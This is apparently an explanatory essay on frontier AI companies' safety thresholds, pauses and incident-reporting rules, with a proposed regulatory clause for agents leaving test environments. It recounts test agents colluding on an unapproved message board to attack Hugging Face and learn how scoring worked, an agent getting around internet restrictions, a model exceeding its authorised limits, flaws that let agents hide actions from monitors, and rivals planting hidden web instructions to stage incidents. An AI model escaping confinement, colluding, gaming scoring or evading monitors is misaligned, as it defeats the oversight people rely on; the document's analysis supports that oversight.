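Anthropic also made its promise easier to keep. About a week before the release, it narrowed its level-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, objected that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it is very hard to stop a determined insider who already has access. If so, it would have been better to admit this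 a year earlier, when no release depended on meeting the standard.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies on published plans for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

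Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers will set the pace. It also thought tests too often failed to show clearly whether a model had reached a threshold. Karnofsky, who had developed and promoted if-then commitments, worked at Anthropic by then and supported the change.

A pledge to pause only if the company has a significant lead will rarely apply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that is right, a company can nearly always say that it has no significant lead, so the pledge would not require it to pause in a close race, the situation that most worries people.

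This is a good example of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. In 2023, when safeguards were well ahead of the models, Anthropic gave up little by promising unconditionally to pause. By 2026 there was a real chance that it would have to keep that promise. The company at least changed the promise openly before breaking it, and published the new text, so outsiders could see which assurances they had lost.

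### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

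No threshold covered an event like this. OpenAI's framework focuses on what models can do and includes little on how the company must respond when a model does it. Staff must check any reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working and review the safeguards. The advisory group can also handle an urgent risk faster than usual, but neither provision requires anyone to stop anything.

A stricter part of the framework might have prevented the attack. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against a model acting on its own before it uses a model at the High level for cybersecurity on a large scale internally. Running 1,200 agents is arguably large-scale use, but the agents were taking a test, and the framework doesn't make clear whether a test counts as a deployment. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which it hadn't applied to its own research, would have prevented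 the break-in.

OpenAI therefore had to improvise. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the work project by project to decide what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by being rewarded for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety.

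OpenAI has a new rule about suspicious activity during the training and testing of advanced models that use tools. If automated monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

This arrangement has all four parts of a fire alarm. The trigger is the monitor's alert, the judges are the staff on call, the response is to pause, and the deadline is half an hour. Staff who can't decide should also pause. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. However, the judges are employees, and the public learns about an alert only if the company discloses it.

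### Astra reaches Critical

While OpenAI was dealing with the break-in, it found that it could not rule out that a different model, Astra, had reached Critical, its highest threshold, for cybersecurity. Astra was still in development. OpenAI reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It tightened security around the model's weights, required monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent, and paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter controls.

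Staff spent the next few weeks gathering evidence, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) summarises. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so staff made a new test from 20 serious flaws that came to light more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it found ways to take over both. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls significantly strengthened protections.

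OpenAI deserves some credit for the classification. One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems, so it could have argued that Astra fell short. Calling a model too dangerous to release in full may also be good advertising, but the classification had drawbacks for OpenAI, which limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that the new safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

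It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development, which slowed a great deal but did not stop. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August because that work met the new controls. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller ones.

On a lenient reading, that met the framework's requirements. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" suitable safeguards, and the company announced stricter controls within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical, so any halt could have been very short. OpenAI could also argue that the clause didn't apply until it formally classed the model on 1 September. On a strict reading, the company should have worked out the Critical standard before it needed one, as it had said it expected to do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*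 (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version before it released Astra 16 days later.

The wording favours the lenient reading. This is mostly a weakness in the wording, because a halt that ends when the company writes down what it considers sufficient can last only an afternoon. People had also expected the top level to mean something more drastic. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* described a critical model under the older four-level version as one that OpenAI should stop training and ideally roll back to an earlier state.

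Without a published standard, outsiders could judge the safeguards only by the results OpenAI chose to report. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made ten different attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

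The real risk is probably lower, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and filters conversations. But its chief executive, or someone he had chosen, still had to decide whether these protections together reduced the risk enough.

### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one that most reliably did what people intended. In one test, staff gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems and cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56% of the time, while Astra never tried.

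The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but didn't announce this until 23 October. In the meantime, the company cut training off from the internet and made teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

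The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, and OpenAI itself decided when to pause and when it was safe to resume.

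At the end of September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was prepared to hold back models like this one when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

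The new arrangements cover the research stage much better than the 2025 framework did. But OpenAI writes that the decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework gave the group a role in every release it covered. The new wording may only mean that the group can't look at every internal step, but it would also allow the company to bypass the group.

### Which responses the thresholds required

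The table separates the responses that followed from a written threshold from those that managers improvised.

| Date | Response | What prompted it | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds level-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Tests couldn't rule out help with weapons | The policy provided for it as a precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI adds High safeguards to ChatGPT agent | The same doubt about biology | The framework requires them for High models, and OpenAI chose to treat the agent as one |
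| July–August 2026 | OpenAI restricts its research systems and pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks the new controls | It couldn't rule out Critical | Yes, and on a strict reading it required more |
| September 2026 | OpenAI strengthens protections before releasing Astra | Astra classed as Critical | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its best models | A research model reached the internet | No |
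| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its limits | Possibly |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks | Its own decision to raise its standards | No |

It isn't clear whether OpenAI shelved the release because of its framework. Under the framework, OpenAI can't release a High or Critical model until it has adequate safeguards against the model acting on its own, and a model that ignores its limits might well fail that condition. However, the company attributed the decision to its safety standards in general.

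When models reached the thresholds, companies mostly improved the safeguards and went on to sell the models. The broadest stops came after incidents or from managers' own judgment, partly because the companies based their frameworks on what models could do rather than on accidents, as Karnofsky had recommended for dangers like biological weapons. But incidents involving hacking agents turned out to be survivable warnings, and OpenAI had no agreed response to the first one.

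Improvising has drawbacks, even though OpenAI stopped costly work twice in three months without being obliged to. It took the July break-in for the company to monitor all of this work properly. Improvised pauses also end when the company that called them is satisfied, and both of OpenAI's were short. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether two weeks was enough in August, although the escape in September suggests that it wasn't.

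### The case for discretion, and the reply

Companies give two main reasons for not making binding commitments to pause, and both are serious. The first is that their rivals may not stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, said that the September pause came at "a real competitive cost". A company that promised to pause whatever its rivals did would be promising to act, every time, like the laboratory in the earlier example that stops while the other four carry on.

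The other reason is that the tests are poor. Astra's perfect score on a public test gave OpenAI weaker evidence than it appeared to, because the model might have seen the answers. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold, even after extensive testing. A company that had committed in 2023 to pause at a particular score might by now have stopped work on a harmless model, or continued with a dangerous one that scored just below the threshold. Managers who can look at all the evidence should usually make better decisions than they would by relying on a number chosen three years earlier.

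Critics reply that a threshold doesn't bind a company that can rewrite it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard a week before having to meet it, and dropped its pledge to pause when a pause had become a real possibility. A company can also weaken a threshold by changing who applies it. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

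Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has paused at all. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call to slow down. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay.

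*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that the delay is real, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in the documents it filed in October before selling its shares to the public, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The post's main complaint is that nobody would punish the company for ending the delay early.

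Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Safety and security work is exempt. The blogger objects that the company decides what counts as safety work. This criticism is fair because research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he calls even its standards "woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that companies should remain liable for the harm they cause and that liability alone won't keep AI safe. Both Anthropic and Mowshowitz, one of its sharper critics, want binding law, which makes the case for relying on voluntary thresholds look weak.

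These thresholds bind companies only loosely, as critics say, but they are still useful. OpenAI would probably not have announced that Astra had reached Critical if it had never defined the term. The definition gave staff something to test for and outsiders specific wording to hold the company to. The companies' two reasons for keeping discretion, poor tests and fear of rivals, don't justify all of it. Poor tests are a reason to let someone use judgment, but that person needn't work for the company. Fear of rivals is a reason to want the same rule for every company.

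### Alarms that ring inside one company

When OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, no other developer had to do anything. Anthropic didn't have to test its own models for the same ability, and Google didn't have to delay a release. A company's trigger sets off a process only within that company, which then decides what to tell the others.

The companies also use different scales. Anthropic's safety levels don't correspond exactly to OpenAI's High and Critical, so a manager at one company can't easily tell whether another company's announcement should worry her. An announcement that Astra had reached a level in OpenAI's framework therefore can't serve as the shared signal the five laboratories needed.

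OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at a coordinated plan between companies, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). Eleven weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI was still asking for shared thresholds and wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

OpenAI suggested basing safety thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. As a start, OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time. A numerical threshold would be harder to dispute than one based on a phrase like "many hardened systems". But perplexity depends on the test text,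 so every company would have to use the same text and keep it out of its training data. Perplexity also measures general ability, and a model could be dangerous at hacking without being unusually good at everything else.

Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Someone would have to check the dates, but the rule would be easier to apply than a threshold based on danger, because the wait would start when training ends and no one would have to judge the risk.

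Existing law doesn't yet set a common trigger, because governments have largely built on the companies' own documents. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union, and the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation. A law that requires each company to publish and follow a framework may let a regulator punish a company for breaking its own rules, but thresholds can still differ from company to company.

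Under one provision of the 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements for an ability if another developer releases a model that reaches High or Critical in that ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This has some logic, since OpenAI's safeguards do less good once an attacker can use another company's model. But if several companies adopted the same clause, their safeguards could all end up only slightly better than those of the least careful developer.

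## How to write a trigger: the event, the judge and the response

A rule that applied to every developer would stop companies from lowering their standards to match the least careful one, but a badly written rule can miss the events that worry people. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companies to report incidents that meet a certain threshold. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the think tank GovAI, state officials said that September that the break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents attacked the company, hadn't met the threshold.

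### Waiting for somebody to get hurt

That law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "serious incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such rules catch the incidents that ought to worry governments.

The assessment uses eight criteria, chosen from 27 found in AI law and in rules on disease, finance, cybersecurity and industrial safety. An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it falls in an excluded area, such as military use. Three kinds of event then go straight to the highest level: a model's help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. For anything else, the assessor asks whether the incident shares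 a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is on a five-point scale, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether the damage is permanent. Finally, the assessor asks whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

Gomez and colleagues applied these questions to ten documented incidents. They judged that five needed international coordination, two deserved an alert, and three needed no international response. The clearest of the five was a Chinese-linked group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure. One of the two alerts concerned Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and found 1.5 million access tokens, though little harm followed. The three discarded incidents included OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about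 a user who later carried out a school shooting. The assessors ruled this case out at the first question because they saw the chatbot as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as a cause of it.

They also found that the EU and California rules, as they stood in April 2026, mostly apply only after harm has occurred. All four of the AI Act's categories of serious incident require harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. In California, the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Only one California provision applies without confirmed harm. It covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it.

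Waiting for harm is reasonable when the same person can see both the cause and the result. With AI, a developer may know that somebody has stolen a model but not what the thief did with it, and a hospital may treat the victims without knowing that a model was involved. If a rule requires both facts, nobody can make the report. Gomez and colleagues would act before any harm when nobody can see both cause and result, when there is little time to intervene, and when severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely. The health regulations treat a single case of smallpox in much the same way.

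The stress tests are weaker evidence than the reading of the laws. Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they had no independent list of which incidents deserved escalation. It is also unclear why sexualised deepfakes and the psychological effects of chatbots both escalated on severity once the assessors had grouped individual cases together. Neither reached level 4, which escalation on severity requires, in any category of harm, so the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgment. The finding that the laws require a response only after harm has occurred doesn't depend on the stress tests, because it comes from the laws' wording.

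American officials have since moved towards counting events that have no victims. In October 2026 three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for developers, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that doesn't meet this definition but creates a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident.

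The definition of an incident would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. The definition of a near miss is much looser, since almost any software bug creates a foreseeable risk of something, and a company that reported every bug would make the serious ones hard to spot. The near-miss definition would be easier to apply if it required the agent to have got past at least one control.

### Counting, and harms without a date

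Some harms are small individually but large in total. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues would score one such image at 2 or 3 out of 5 and all the images together at 4 or 5. At the peak, an alarm triggered by every image would have gone off nearly twice a second, while one that required a single image to cause severe harm would never have gone off.

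European financial regulators deal with a similar problem by requiring firms to add up computer failures that share a root cause. They also use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000. California's thresholds for a catastrophe are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, much like those in the draft law that Anthropic promoted. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall far below California's thresholds.

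A count can also rise because people have become more willing to report, as happened with cheating at Edinburgh. Counts work better when they come from records that companies keep anyway.

Other harms have no starting date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Using that figure as the trigger would set off the alarm every week until people ignored it, while leaving it out would mean the alarm never rang. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and act when losses exceed a preset level. A regulator might require an investigation if the share of users showing these signs rose from 0.07% to 0.09% and stayed there for four weeks. Among 800 million users, that increase would be about 160,000 people.

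This is probably the best available trigger for slow harms, but it treats the present level as normal, and half a million people a week may already be too many. It also requires companies to measure the same thing. Anthropic publishes figures on conversations that might disempower users, which only partly overlap with what OpenAI counts. Until somebody settles the definitions, each company will in effect choose its own baseline. A regulator would therefore do better to pair this trigger with a fixed test, like the scripted conversations suggested earlier for suicidal users.

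### When a concrete line drifts from the danger

AI researchers also have doubts about fixed triggers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

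The interviewers asked researchers about "red lines", defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed, which makes them closer to triggers than to outright bans. The researchers were split on whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters expected them to be hard to put into practice. Almost all the researchers favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reporting, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds, often without being asked.

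One forecasting researcher objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it stands for. For example, one professor's milestone for automated research is a model that writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct. Testers could check that fairly easily, but a model might pass and still be unable to tell which experiments to run. Another might fail yet greatly speed up research by choosing experiments well and leaving the code to people. A trigger set at 10,000 lines would stop the first model and miss the second. Setting the trigger at "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the actual danger, but lawyers would argue about what the term meant.

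Other researchers worried about enforcement and timing. One called checking compliance "a nightmare". Another said that a line drawn too early could hold back useful work and one drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to reserve models that could automate research for internal use, so outsiders might not know that such a model existed.

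The sample can't show how common these opinions are. Only 14% of those invited took part, some came through the interviewers' professional connections, and one person devised the categories for sorting the answers. The complaint still deserves attention because the reasoning is sound. It applies most strongly to capabilities, where tests measure a proxy for the feared harm. When an agent breaks into somebody else's computer, the event is itself the harm, or a small example of it, so a precise definition leaves out less of what matters. Choosing transparency instead doesn't avoid the problem, because a reporting rule still has to specify what companies must report.

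### Who decides, and when the clock starts

A developer has the records and can judge an incident fastest, but Gomez and colleagues note that it has the least incentive to report one. An outside auditor is more independent, though less so if the company chooses and pays it. A regulator can demand records and impose penalties, provided it has staff who understand them. The main American agency for testing AI has an annual budget of $15m, compared with almost $90m for Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. An international body might be the only judge that rival governments would accept, but it would have to depend on those governments for evidence, as WHO had to in January 2020.

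These judges could share the work. The developer's own monitors can start a short pause within minutes, because that step doesn't require impartiality. An investigator from the regulator can then decide whether the event met the definition. An international body is best placed to warn other countries, which requires less trust than ruling on who was at fault.

Deadlines need a defined starting point, as two cases from 2026 show. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police learned of it in early October. A rule requiring the company to report within 72 hours of detection would have saved about a week, but most of the delay came before detection. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI learned of it in August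 and told the Australian government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The same rule would have saved several weeks in that case, but not the time before OpenAI noticed.

If a deadline starts only when the company learns of an event, it rewards the company for looking less carefully, a flaw Lior also saw in a duty to warn. A deadline for looking would help, for example by requiring staff or software to review the record of every agent's run within a week.

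### When half the alarms are false

Whoever the judge is, rare incidents will bring many false alarms, as they did with missile warnings and essay detectors. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports a year that an AI agent has left its test environment, and 10 of them are real. Its staff check each report quickly against the developer's records. The check catches 90% of the real incidents and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

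10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false alarms

The check raises about 18.5 alarms a year, and 9 of them are real, so each alarm has about a 49% chance of being real. The check also misses one real incident a year.

Suppose the regulator also asks for near misses and gets 2,000 reports, of which 20 need action. The same check produces 18 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms are real. Wider reporting finds twice as many real problems, but each alarm is much less likely to be real. This is a reason to give near misses a milder response than breaches, but not to ignore them.

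If investigators recheck the original 18.5 alarms with a method that is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, they will confirm 8.1 real incidents and about 0.5 false ones. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 94%, but the regulator now misses almost two of the ten real incidents. In practice the two checks would share some mistakes, since both rely on the developer's records. These figures still support a short, cheap response after the quick check and a long, expensive one only after the investigation.

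### A response that can end

The response should be proportionate to what the judge knows at the time, and it must be something that the people responsible can carry out. Withdrawing a model achieves little if its weights are already public. An order to stop testing the model is easier to obey and doesn't cut off hospitals or businesses that use it.

Drafters tend to spend less effort on how a restriction ends. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out criteria for ending the treaty itself. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave early.

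Finke compares several ways to end or relax a limit on the computing power that developers may use. A fixed end date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but a developer that expects the limit to lapse can spend the time preparing a bigger project. A council of experts can assess whether the danger has fallen, but governments may disagree with its judgment or refuse to be bound by it. Whatever the condition, companies with money at stake will try to satisfy its wording, and people who oppose AI may try to keep it from being met. Finke recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation specifying the conditions for what comes next.

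He is writing about an agreement between NATO countries and China that would last for years. A response to one incident should last weeks, so its conditions can be simpler, but it also needs both a date and a test. The company could wait out a restriction that had only a date without repairing anything, and a cautious official could keep one that had only a test going forever.

The test also has to be large enough. If testers run an agent *n* times in a repaired environment and it never escapes, they can be about 95% confident that the chance of an escape is below 3/*n* per run. After 300 clean runs, the chance could still be 1%, and a developer that then ran 1,200 agents, as OpenAI did in July, could expect up to 12 escapes. Lowering that limit to one escape would take 3,600 clean runs, or three for every agent the developer plans to use. This calculation assumes that each agent acts alone,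 but OpenAI's agents had been sending one another messages.

### Staging and hiding

If a rule can stop a company's work, its rivals have a reason to trigger it. A competitor could plant hidden instructions on a web page, wait for another company's agent to read them and misbehave, and then file a report. Under the American guidance, an event doesn't count as a control incident if an adversary directed the agent in this way. That exclusion protects companies from staged incidents, but it also lets a company blame an unknown attacker for something its agent did unprompted. It would be safer to keep the short pause in force while investigators find out who was responsible, and to require the company to show that it was someone else. Anyone who knowingly stages an incident or files a false report should face a penalty.

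Companies are more likely to hide an incident than to stage one. Suppose reporting a breach leads to a response that costs the company 10 million dollars. If it stays silent, there is a one in four chance that somebody finds out, in which case it pays the same 10 million plus a penalty *P*. Silence is the cheaper choice unless

0.25 × (10 + *P*) > 10,

so the penalty has to exceed 30 million dollars. California's maximum is 1 million per violation. With the same chance of discovery, that would persuade a company to report only if the response cost it less than about 330,000 dollars. The low maximum matters less at present, since a report in California doesn't oblige the company to stop anything, and a company caught hiding a breach would also lose customers' trust. It would matter a great deal if legislators attached a costly response and left the penalty alone.

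A higher chance of discovery reduces the penalty needed. If that chance were one in two, a penalty of 10 million would be enough. Tamper-resistant records, protection for employees who speak up and unannounced inspections would all help. So might GovAI's proposal for a trial of safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Companies may need this protection because, as Hoefer explains, a frank report sets out what failed and what engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. But a safe harbour shouldn't cover the harm itself, or a company could escape liability by reporting it promptly.

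### A clause for agents that leave a test environment

A clause like this one would combine the event, the judge and the response. Its numbers are guesses, and regulators should revise them after a year of use.

1. A breach occurs when an AI agent that a developer is training or testing reads, changes or sends data on a computer system that the developer has not authorised it to use. A near miss occurs when the agent gets past at least one control intended to confine it, but another control stops it before it does any of these things.
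2. The developer must review the record of every agent's run within seven days. It must report a breach or near miss to the regulator within 24 hours of finding evidence, and tell the owner of any affected system at the same time. Anyone else may file a report, which the regulator must check against the developer's records within 24 hours.
3. If the developer finds evidence of a breach, or the regulator's check supports a report of one, the developer must stop running that model as an agent in training and testing within one hour, and preserve the records.
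4. An investigator whom the regulator appoints and pays must decide within 72 hours whether the event was a breach, a near miss or neither. If the investigator misses this deadline, the pause continues for up to four more days.
5. After a breach, the pause lasts until the developer has repaired the fault and outside testers have run the repaired environment three times for every agent the developer plans to use, without an escape. It ends after 30 days in any case, unless the regulator renews it with published reasons.
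6. After a near miss, the developer may continue but must repair the fault within 14 days.
7. The regulator must describe the fault to other developers within seven days, and they must check their own systems for it within 14.

A real breach shows how this would work. In a test, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It did this 20 times in May and August 2026. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

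A rule triggered only by harm would have missed this, because the model hacked nothing and hurt nobody. The model breached the clause the first time it sent data to a system it had no permission to use. The weekly review should have found the May applications by early June. Anthropic would then have paused the model's tests and blocked the live website, and the August applications would probably not have happened. The pause would have been short because the repair was easy.

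Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the software confining it and tries to connect to the internet, but a firewall stops it. This is a near miss, so the developer reports the flaw, repairs it within two weeks and carries on testing. Other developers that use the same software also learn of the flaw, which may be the most useful part of the response. But if the agent had read a file on another of the developer's servers before the firewall stopped it, the clause would count this as a breach, even though nobody outside the company was affected. This rule is strict, and developers would complain about it. The argument for it is that an agent that can move through its developer's network has already escaped from the place where people were watching it.

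Suppose a small retailer reports that a developer's agent has placed hundreds of fake orders. The orders came from computers that the developer rents out, so the report passes the quick check and the pause begins. Within 72 hours the investigator finds that a customer had rented the machines and written an ordinary script to place the orders. The pause ends and nobody pays a fine, because the retailer made an honest mistake. With 9.5 false alarms a year, each pausing one model's testing for up to three days, the whole industry would lose at most 28.5 days of testing a year. That seems acceptable, although a company that loses three days just before a release will disagree.

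The clause would do nothing about an agent that causes harm on a system it is allowed to use, or about a model with public weights whose user ignores the law.

### The rules that existed in December 2026

None of the main rules in force or agreed by December 2026 resembled this clause. The table shows which parts of an alarm each rule contained.

| Rule | Trigger | Judge | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
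| EU AI Act | A serious incident, which mostly means harm that has occurred | The developer, then EU regulators | A report; no automatic limit on the model |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, mostly after harm | The developer, then the state | A report; no automatic limit |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | The developer, then a new state office | A report; no automatic limit |
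| Illinois' audits | None; an audit is a routine check | An outside auditor | None tied to a particular event |
| White House accord | Any problem that the company's checks find | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Fix the problem; no deadline |
| US–China channel | An "incident", which neither side has publicly defined | Not publicly named | Contact between the governments |

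The EU and the American states have gone furthest in specifying an event and a deadline. California allows 15 days for most reports, but only 24 hours when life is in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A voluntary EU code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, sets limits of two to 15 days depending on the harm. But a report doesn't guarantee further action. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, yet the EU's rules didn't require an outside investigation or oblige the company to share what it had learned with other developers. EU regulators can order a company to restrict a model, but a report doesn't compel them to.

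Audits, as in Illinois, provide a more independent judge and could uncover incidents a company had hidden. An auditor who visits on a schedule won't stop an agent in the middle of an attack, so audits work best alongside a trigger.

The White House accord of 29 September has the most elaborate set of judges, but they have no power to enforce their findings. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models and keep them from getting into other systems in unintended ways. They also promised to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check these controls, and a board committee make sure any faults are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests. Lee and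 Hedlin add that it sets no deadlines and doesn't require companies to report to regulators.

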